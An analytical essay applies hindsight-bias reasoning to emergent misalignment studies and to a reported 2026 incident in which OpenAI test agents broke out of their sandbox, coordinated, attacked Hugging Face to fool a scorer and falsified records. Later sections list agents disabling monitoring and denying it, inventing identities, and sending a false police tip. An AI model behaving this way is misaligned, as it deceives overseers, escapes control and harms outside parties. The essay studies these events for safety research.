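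Studies with other designs provide much more evidence. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small effect, a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If people's answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.39 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't.

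Hindsight bias is real but usually modest. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds that students gave it, which would turn 10% into 18% or 50% into 67%. The bias is also hard to get rid of. Guilbault and colleagues found that it was just as large in studies that tried to reduce it as in those that didn't. In a 1977 experiment described in *I knew it all along*, Fischhoff warned people about the bias and told them to avoid it, but they still showed it.

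Hindsight bias also affects judgements about research. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff studied how people react to the results of scientific experiments, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 participants and an effect size of 0.40. A reader who has just learned a surprising result is therefore a poor judge of whether she would have expected it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the long-term danger as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

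### Five questions

Since trying harder does not remove the bias, it is better to rely on evidence that hindsight can't change. When somebody claims that a theory predicted an outcome, or that people should have foreseen it, one can ask:

1. Did anybody record the prediction beforehand?
2. How specific was it?
3. What probability did it carry?
4. Which other outcomes would supporters of the same theory have claimed as successes?
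5. What would deriving it have cost?

A written record matters because honest people misremember what they predicted, as the Nixon study found. The score then depends on how specific the recorded prediction was and what probability it gave. Suppose that 20 different things could happen. A forecaster who thinks them all equally likely gives each one 5%, so her surprisal is 4.3 bits whatever happens. A second forecaster who gave the actual outcome 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit. The 3.3-bit difference is a factor of ten, so anyone who had found the two forecasters' theories equally credible should now favour the second by ten to one.

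The second forecaster took a risk to get this result. She spread her remaining 50% over the 19 other outcomes, so each got only 2.6%. If one of those had happened, her surprisal would have been 5.2 bits, which is worse than if she had spread the probability evenly over all 20.

Some people predict only that "something odd will happen". To score them, one can divide the surprisal into a part for the class of outcomes and a part for the particular one:

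$$-\log_2 P(\text{outcome})=-\log_2 P(\text{class})-\log_2 P(\text{outcome}\mid\text{class}).$$

If a forecaster was 90% sure that something odd would happen, and it did, the surprisal of getting an odd outcome is only 0.15 bits. If he thought 20 odd outcomes were equally likely, the particular one that occurred adds another 4.3 bits. He can fairly claim to have predicted an odd outcome, but not this particular one.

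Asking about other outcomes guards against a theory that seems to explain everything. If its supporters would have said "our theory made that 50% likely" after any of 20 mutually exclusive outcomes, their claims add up to 1,000%. One way to check is to describe several outcomes, only one of them real, to supporters who don't know which it is, and ask them what the theory implies. Fischhoff's students found an outcome easier to believe when they thought it had happened, even if it hadn't, and a flexible theory makes such an outcome even easier to believe.

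A record of predictions isn't enough to tell whether an outcome was foreseeable, because a correct prediction may be a lucky guess and an outcome may be foreseeable even if nobody predicted it. Whether people could reasonably have foreseen it depends on how much work it would have taken to figure out from what they knew. The birthday problem, for example, takes a few minutes to solve. Sometimes an easy experiment would have revealed the outcome, but the work then includes thinking of that experiment. If it was one of 500 equally promising experiments, a researcher would have had to run about 250 of them, on average, before finding the result.

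### A model that learned more than insecure code

A recent surprise in AI research is a good case for these questions. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues reported the results of fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the examples as 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with vulnerable code.

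The fine-tuned model sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that it expressed a wish to kill people or take over the world. Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for a podcast, mentions a model that added Hitler's cabinet to the guest list for a historical dinner party. Betley and his co-authors called this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here means that narrow training led to broad bad behaviour, not that an ability appeared as models got larger.

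The main control was a model fine-tuned on secure code, which did not show the effect. Neither did a model trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Insecure code was therefore not enough by itself to cause the effect. It also mattered that the model was giving the code to people who hadn't asked for it.

Schreiber and Goldstein note that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and his co-authors chose after seeing interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had committed to in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was, just as a prediction recorded in advance is more reliable than one recalled later. A critic on LessWrong added that a version of GPT-4o trained to comply with harmful requests scored about 5% on the 48 questions. That makes the 6% rate less striking as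 a measure of the effect of training on insecure code, although it is still well above the rate after training on secure code.

*Nature* published a version of the paper in January 2026. In an April 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) had already reported that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and also appeared in models not yet trained on human preferences.

### Did anybody predict it?

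Betley's team discovered the effect by accident, according to Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Evans told the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted it. He also confirmed that the team had asked people to predict the result in "a little survey", without telling them that it was surprising, and they did not expect it.

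This is the right kind of evidence, because the team asked people who didn't yet know the answer. But Evans's brief description isn't enough to calculate a surprisal, which would require the options people saw and the probabilities they gave. It would also matter who they were, since a result that surprises a few colleagues might not surprise a specialist in fine-tuning.

Some of the reasoning needed to predict the result was already available and took little effort. In an online comment, Evans agreed that when the training examples consist only of insecure code, nothing in them discourages the model from behaving badly on other subjects. He would still have expected normal answers, because fine-tuning through OpenAI's service usually preserves what a model can do outside the training examples. Before the experiment, these two arguments supported opposite predictions. Now the first looks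 like an explanation and the second is easy to forget, much as students who thought the British had won found the British officers' defeats more relevant.

### The dispute on LessWrong

Participants in a LessWrong exchange discussed whether emergent misalignment should count as a surprise. One wrote that it was exactly the kind of thing he would have predicted five years earlier. In his view, nobody understands current training methods well enough to know how a system will generalise from its training, except that it will not end up with the goals its makers wanted. He thought it odd to concentrate on fixing this particular failure, because there would be many others. He took the main lesson to be how little people can predict or control such failures.

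The other participant agreed that a complex system nobody understands will probably do unwanted things, but he thought the specific finding had changed some common views about AI. The misaligned models behaved like cartoon villains, not like minds with strange and incomprehensible goals. The behaviour seemed to come from recognisable characters that models learn from text about malicious people, and seemed easy to reverse with a few good examples.

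The first participant had predicted the kind of outcome, but he accepted that nobody had predicted its specific form. He listed other outcomes he would have considered possible, such as a model that cared only about stimulating its own reward, one that followed a moral principle nobody understood, or one devoted to predicting the next token. Any of these would have fitted his theory as well as a villain did.

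Suppose there were 20 strange ways the fine-tuned model might have changed, and three forecasters had written down their views before the experiment. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Forecast | Some odd change | The change that occurred | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to other questions will stay normal | 10% | 0.5% | 7.6 bits |
| Something odd will happen, but nobody can say what | 90% | 4.5% | 4.5 bits |
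| The model will behave like a villain | 90% | 50% | 1.0 bit |

On these figures, the general pessimist deserves credit for doing about 3 bits better than somebody who expected normal answers, but only if he was 90% sure that *this* experiment would have an odd result. That confidence doesn't follow from thinking that training will go wrong somewhere. If he gave 90% to an odd result every time a developer fine-tuned a model, he would have a surprisal of 3.3 bits whenever the model simply did its new job, compared with 0.15 bits for somebody who was 90% confident that it would.

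His theory therefore gives a developer a reason to test a fine-tuned model on unrelated questions, but little help in predicting the results. The more specific lessons are useful to the extent that they hold up in later experiments, and some have held up better than others.

### Villains in the training data

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in GPT-4o by training it on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same subjects did not cause it. They suggest that the effect is surprising because people describe the training task and the result in different words, such as "insecure code" and "generally evil". Both may involve some of the same activity in the network.

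To investigate, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. Then they strengthened or weakened these features to see how the model's answers changed. The feature they called the "toxic persona" had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in fine-tuned models.

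Later work links such features to the text that models first learn from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four other models. They searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also argues that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. This supports the second LessWrong participant's point about malicious characters.

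Harmless training examples can also cause misalignment. *Position* (2026) describes models trained on odd but harmless preferences. When a model was trained on examples expressing unusual aesthetic tastes, 5.9% of its coherent answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier study of insecure code. This counts against the explanation in Evans's talk that the effect occurs because fine-tuning encourages malicious behaviour in one area. At least some of the misalignment seems to come from unusual training of any kind.

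There is also reason to doubt the claim that the effect is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to undo it. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first showed an even quicker recovery, but largely because the good and bad examples had answers of different lengths. When the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training changed.

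### Predicting which questions will get bad answers

Li and colleagues argue that the effect of fine-tuning is predictable from the original model, and reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They ran each original model on the fine-tuning examples and on 822 test questions, and recorded its internal activity as lists of numbers. They then averaged the lists for the examples and measured how far each test question's list was from this average. After fine-tuning, the questions closest to the average tended to get the most evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between a question's distance and how evil its answer was averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

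A model instructed to be evil could give evil answers to these questions, so the result may not apply equally to ordinary questions. Li and colleagues also averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at a time and reported the layer of the network with the strongest correlation, so a forecast for one question would be less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

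When Li and colleagues changed the format of the training examples but not their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. They conclude that examples in the form of advice, which look more like the test questions, cause more misalignment than examples in the form of code. This fits a prediction that the critic on LessWrong made in 2025, that bad behaviour would spread most readily to questions resembling the training examples. He wrote it down before these results appeared, and it ruled out bad behaviour spreading equally to everything. But he gave no numbers, and he already knew that bad medical advice caused a stronger effect than insecure code.

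A forecaster who knew only about GPT-4o could easily have overestimated the effect in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 openly available models on insecure code, training each one twice. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect both times. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, completed a sentence about being betrayed with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but wrote about confronting the person with a gun after training on insecure code.

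A forecaster who gave each of the 12 models a 90% chance of consistently showing the effect would have had a total surprisal of 33.5 bits, compared with 12 bits for one who gave each model a 50% chance. So the original result was surprising, but treating it as obvious in hindsight would have led to worse forecasts than admitting ignorance.

A forecast also has to specify what "misaligned" means. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of behaviour separately and finds that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours changed. The overall rate depends on who or what judges the answers, how bad an answer must be to count, and which questions the model gets.

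### What would it have cost to find out?

In early 2025, emergent misalignment would have been very difficult to derive from theory, because researchers had no theory that predicted which way a model would generalise. Finding it by experiment would have needed only 6,000 examples, access to OpenAI's fine-tuning service and a few questions about something other than code. The hard part was thinking to ask those questions, since there are many kinds of narrow training and many possible side effects. But a company that was already fine-tuning a model on insecure code could have tested that one model before using it, without searching through all the other possibilities.

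Li and colleagues' method requires even fewer resources, because it needs only the original model, the training examples and some test questions. But they could not have known that distance predicts bad answers without first fine-tuning models and examining the results. Even now, the method ranks questions by risk but does not predict whether a new model will show the effect at all. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest checking the model repeatedly during fine-tuning. In five of the seven training runs where the effect appeared, they could have stopped training before it appeared and kept at least 90% of the skill the model was learning.

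## Were the AI break-ins of 2026 foreseeable?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other developers soon disclosed break-ins of their own. The Hugging Face case is the best documented, because on 26 August OpenAI and a group of outside investigators each published a long report about it.

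### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a piece of software into a working attack. In each of the 898 tasks, an agent is given some software and a weakness in it, and has to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct connection to the internet. The company had switched off some of the usual safeguards to find out what the models could do without them.

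Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had written. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, running their own commands on dozens of its servers and copying some private data. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems to read the transcripts, so their counts are approximate.

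Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, also took part. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. A few declined, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

Wijk and his co-authors found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents seemed to be after the answers, but they had already found a way to produce the flag for any task within hours. They had also read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the flag alone would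 have been enough.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Three days later, OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity in its own network. Its staff found Hugging Face login details in files the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced some because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that this was how OpenAI found out it was responsible.

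### Warnings from before July

The older warnings are very general. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a blog post from 24 July, mentions the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole world into them. It also cites the scenario *AI 2027*, which argued that training models to complete long tasks would give them goals based on success, which they would pursue in ways nobody intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's own example from about ten years ago, a program that kept collecting the same targets in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race.

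Other evidence was more recent. The blog post describes two incidents in tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos a few months earlier. In one, the model came across the answers to a test, and a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words suggested that it was thinking about how to cover its tracks. In the other, it hacked its way onto the open internet and, without being asked, posted details of how it had done so. METR published a risk report on 19 May. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents had cheated in at least 16% of their successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

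The most specific warnings came from OpenAI's own systems. On 8 May, an agent that couldn't finish a task offline tried to reach the internet through a shared software service. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents had got online without permission, and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. By 5 July, agents had overloaded the service and gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its security tests on 7 July.

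People who know about an incident can use it to make predictions. The last column of this table shows how specific a prediction they could have made from each incident.

| Date | Warning or incident | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Omohundro argues that agents with very different goals will seek resources | In kind |
| About 2016 | OpenAI's boat-racing program collects targets instead of finishing | In kind |
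| 2025 | *AI 2027* describes agents that pursue success in unintended ways | In kind |
| 2025 | Palisade Research's agents tamper with a chess game to win | In kind |
| Early 2026 | Claude Mythos gets out of a test environment | In kind, but close to the July case |
| 19 May 2026 | METR reports cheating in at least 16% of successful long runs | In kind, with a frequency |
| Before July 2026 | ExploitGym's developers say some of its tasks may be impossible | In detail about one cause, but not its effects |
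| May 2026 | OpenAI's agents leave notes for one another and get online | In detail about the behaviour |
| 27 June 2026 | OpenAI's staff find a message board in an ExploitGym run | In detail about the test and the behaviour |
| 5 July 2026 | OpenAI's staff find that agents control a shared service | In detail about what the agents could do |

The public warnings do well on the first of the five questions for judging a claimed prediction, since people wrote them down beforehand. They do badly on specificity and probability, because none gave a date or a probability for an AI system breaking into an outside company. METR's figure comes closest, but it covers cheating, most of which is far less serious than a break-in.

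Anyone compiling such a table after the event will also tend to choose the warnings that came true. A complete list would include people who expected the opposite. The blog post mentions critics of the paperclip story who argued that language models don't have goals and mostly imitate people. The date of publication matters too. thezvi's *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* points out that OpenAI disclosed alignment problems in an internal model on 20 July. That was a week after the attack, so the disclosure could not have served as a public warning.

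### What OpenAI had prepared for

OpenAI's sandbox included controls against unauthorised network use, so the company must have thought that an agent might try to get out. But it had not prepared for agents that worked together and found unknown weaknesses in the software they needed for their tasks.

OpenAI already had systems that monitored models' written reasoning for worrying behaviour, but they covered many of its training runs and not these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour. Even so, monitoring these tests would not have required new technology, which makes the failure to do it harder to defend.

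The information was also divided between teams. In May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board, but the leaders who handled the incident on 5 July didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. This resembles the Firestone case, in which nobody had the whole picture. The decision of 27 June is harder to explain this way, because the responders had already connected the alert with the message board. They may have been dealing with many harmless alerts, but OpenAI gives no figures that would let outsiders judge this. The company now says some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

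Most of this account comes from OpenAI alone. The independent investigation did not cover the training incidents in May or the company's response to the warnings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

### Was it a rare combination of events?

OpenAI's technical report attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. But all three were present before the July runs. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent, and its agents had been leaving one another messages since May. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, though the company seems to have worked this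 out only afterwards.

The three causes also reinforced one another. Agents with unsolved tasks kept trying, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to find the message board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. An unsolved task was therefore

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. If the causes had been independent, one could multiply their probabilities to get a small number, but here an impossible task made the other two more likely to matter.

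The number of agents made an escape more likely as well. Suppose, as an invented example, that only one agent in 10,000 would find a way to contact the others. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-0.9999^{20{,}000}\approx 86\%.$$

Copies of the same model are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. But a single success could be enough, because the agent that succeeded could leave messages for the others.

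The scoring also gave agents no reason to admit failure. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors studied it, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. An agent that couldn't solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. If success scores 1, failure scores 0, and $q$ is the chance of getting away with cheating, the expected score from cheating is

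$$q\times 1+(1-q)\times 0=q.$$

Admitting failure scores 0, so cheating has a higher expected score whenever $q$ is above zero. But in Steinhardt's example, deception was worthwhile only when it was very likely to go unnoticed.

Anybody who knew the scoring rules could have done this calculation in a minute, but it applies to the models only if they were score-maximisers. The evidence on that is in OpenAI's training records, where the company found afterwards that it had sometimes rewarded models for similar cheating and that they probed systems outside their tasks more often as training went on.

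People who knew only the public versions of these models could easily have underestimated the risk. OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers use. The test therefore made such attacks more likely, and it also lacked the monitoring that could have caught them.

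### Should anyone have been surprised?

The blog post of 24 July says that "none of this is conceptually new or surprising". Systems that look for solutions will exploit any weakness that helps, and by 2026 AI models were very good at finding weaknesses. Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that Hugging Face said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been anticipating. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". A second post, Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, says this is hard to understand in somebody who had read the literature on AI risk, and that the incident should have been "the most bog-standard possible expectation".

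The public warnings support this, but only for predictions of the general kind of event. Although the break-in had already happened, the first post wrongly guessed that the model was GPT-6 and that it was trying to get the answers to the test.

Altman's reaction is also weak evidence that he had thought the incident unlikely. Carlsmith had been nearly certain he would see something like the simulated village, and it still affected him. Without a forecast from Altman before July, we can't tell whether the incident changed his estimate or only his feelings.

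Other critics blamed OpenAI for failing to account for what its models could do. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi called the incident a "colossal failure of supervision and procedure", on top of failures in the models and the infrastructure. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came close to accepting part of this criticism when he suggested, according to Fortune's *OpenAI president says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face indicative* (2026), that the models were good at so many things that it was hard to keep track of any one ability.

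OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out how well its models could attack software, but it already needed to know that to build a strong enough sandbox. In June it could reasonably claim some ignorance. By 5 July it had much less excuse, because its agents had already taken control of a service inside the test environment. The internal record from May to July is the best evidence for this criticism.

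These views are compatible, since a company can fail to prepare for something it has good reason to expect. Anyone who followed the field could have foreseen that some agents would cheat in ExploitGym. By 27 June at the latest, OpenAI could also have foreseen that agents in this test would contact one another and try to get online. To check, the company would have had to pause one test and examine logs it already had. An attack on Hugging Face in particular was harder to foresee, although an agent had used somebody else's login to search Hugging Face's website in May.

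Ajeya Cotra, a specialist and one of the METR investigators, began work after OpenAI had announced the break-in, but much of the detail still surprised her. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she had got wrong. She had expected a few agents to have escaped separately, not hundreds working together. She had thought that reports of agents leaving notes might be garbled, and had assumed that the agents wanted the answers. She did not expect agents to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, or to put so much effort into falsifying records of their actions.

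OpenAI's staff could have corrected Cotra about the messages, because they had seen some in May. She mentions no earlier prediction that agents would sacrifice their own scores for one another. The simple theory that each agent was trying to maximise its own score also does not easily explain these sacrifices, although OpenAI had trained some of its models to work in teams.

### Did expectations change after July?

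Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists disclosures up to 23 October. The incidents look less like a series of failures after a clear warning when they are ordered by when they happened rather than when they were disclosed. The table also includes two cases from ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

| Developer | Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
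|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini broke into three companies during a security test | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI | An agent got into an Australian health statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| Anthropic | Claude models broke into three organisations during security tests | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October |
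| Anthropic | Mythos 5 invented identities to get malware approved | Summer | 23 October |
| Meta | A model broke into another company during a security test | By 5 August | 5 August |
| OpenAI | An agent turned off security alerts during a repair | 3 October | October |
| OpenAI | An agent removed a monitoring tool and denied it | Found on 6 October | October |

At least three of these incidents happened before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, so they can't show whether anybody learned from it. They do show that the Hugging Face attack was less isolated than it first seemed. Financiarul, citing Fortune, reported over 100 such incidents by mid-October.

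The security-test cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google are linked, so they are not three independent confirmations that models tend to break out. A start-up called Irregular ran the tests at Meta and Google, and said Meta's case involved the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Anthropic's models had instructions to break into another machine on the network as part of a fictional scenario. One needs little theory to predict that such a model might attack a real machine if somebody connects the test to the internet by mistake. These cases therefore support the critics who blame poor security more than those who blame the models' goals.

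Anthropic found its three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, which is about one incident in every 47,000 runs. If all runs carried the same risk, somebody who read 1,000 of them would have had about a 2% chance of seeing an incident. A developer can therefore find no problems in a large sample and still have a break-in elsewhere in its records.

The false tip to the police fits neither public explanation well. Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages, one of which was a form for information about unsolved murders. It didn't need to exploit a weakness or be unusually capable to submit the tip. A prediction that an agent with internet access will sometimes do something harmful would have covered this case, but only because it is broad enough to cover almost anything.

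OpenAI's actions are the clearest signs that expectations changed. It paused some training, extended monitoring to tests like ExploitGym, and in September delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes acted without authorisation. In 2023 Altman had criticised a letter calling for a pause in AI development, according to Forkast. By September 2026 he had told Axios that he suspected progress on safety would set the pace "from here on" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026).

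The Hugging Face incident may not have caused all of these changes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also decided that another model, Astra, posed a critical cybersecurity risk.

OpenAI also came to expect a different kind of problem. It writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it updates with new incidents, that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later as a case of models using unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks, which can happen without any hacking.

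In the two October incidents, for example, neither agent was taking a security test. One was doing a repair and took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to turn off the alerts. The other was moving a program and removed its monitoring tool to match a reference version. OpenAI had warned in August that future incidents might not resemble the Hugging Face case, so it had predicted incidents of this general kind. In October it said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for them.

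## How can one prepare for outcomes foreseen only in kind?

A failure that happens once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 tests. If people use the system 10 million times, the failure will happen about ten times. A developer can therefore test a model carefully, find nothing wrong, and still be nearly certain to see the failure after release. Preparing for such failures means deciding how much to trust a clean test record, and what to do about ones that nobody can yet describe in detail.

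### What does a clean test record show?

Suppose a model passes $n$ independent tests without a single failure. If it fails each test with probability $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out any failure rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out is given by

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

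By the statisticians' rule of three, a system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.03%, which would mean 3,000 failures in 10 million uses. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take 3 million tests without a failure. The true rate may be far below the limit.

The rule requires independent tests. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the model always handles all versions of a question in the same way, the tester has only 100 independent results and the limit is 3%.

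The tests must also resemble actual use. Suppose 1% of requests are in a language that the tests left out, and the model fails on one in 20 of them. The overall failure rate is then 0.05%, which is above the calculated limit of 0.03%. Another million tests in the original languages would lower that limit to 0.0003% without changing the actual failure rate. The same problem arises if a model can distinguish tests from actual use, because it may behave differently in each.

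### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

The rule of three gives every passed test equal weight, although some passes are much closer to failure than others. A model might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000 and comply once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this one-in-10,000 chance the request's elicitation probability, and use such probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet happened.

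They begin with a sample of perhaps 1,000 requests and calculate the elicitation probability of each one. Multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token of a particular harmful answer shows how likely that answer is, even if it is far too rare to find by repeated sampling. They then take the ten highest elicitation probabilities and fit a curve to them. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ reaches, the curve has the form

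$$-\ln Q(n)=k\,n^{-c}.$$

This has the same form as the Apple group's formula for test scores, with the number of requests in place of training compute. Jones and his co-authors chose it based on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics which shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three patterns. They assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, so they call this the Gumbel-tail method.

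Suppose, as an invented example, that the most dangerous request has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, the most dangerous request in 10,000 will succeed once in 100 tries, and the most dangerous in 100,000 once in ten. None of the first 1,000 requests would have looked like a serious problem by itself.

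The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the same scores, using all the requests instead of only the ten most dangerous. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

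| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail error | Bell-curve error |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the most dangerous request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a chosen danger level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 50, roughly the difference between one failure a week and one a year. The average combines good forecasts with very bad ones, since 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous request were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

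Jones and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that fit a model for a particular job. They asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. But on questions where no prompt in the sample had pushed that probability above 50%, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. Developers most need forecasts in those cases. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

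The method handles differences in scale between testing and use, but not differences in kind. Jones and his co-authors assumed that later requests would come from the same source as the sample, but attackers change their requests when the old ones fail. The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of requests, while popular models handle billions a day. They suggest repeating the calculation after release, when a developer can draw the sample from actual use. Even then, someone has to name a behaviour before the developer can calculate its probability.

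### Knowing where a system will work

A developer who can forecast the conditions in which a system is safe to use may not need to forecast its specific failures. This is the main idea of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. The forecaster needs to predict only the validity of the system's output, meaning how correct, safe or otherwise satisfactory it will be. For instance, a user may want the words of a marketing speech to be surprising but still want to know in advance that they won't be offensive.

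The paper calls the conditions in which a system will predictably work its validity envelope. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be all the situations in which people might use the system. The envelope is the largest part of them, $\mathcal{E}'$, that satisfies

$$\mathbb{V}(\hat p,\mathcal{E}')\ge\omega\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}'}\left[S(\hat p,v)\right]\le\sigma.$$

Here $\mathbb{V}$ is the average validity that the predictor $\hat p$ forecasts, and $\omega$ is the lowest acceptable value. $S$ is again the penalty for a bad forecast of the outcome $v$, and $\sigma$ is the highest average penalty allowed. Inside the envelope, the system must work well enough and the forecasts must be accurate enough to rely on. Outside it, people can do the job another way or refuse to use the system.

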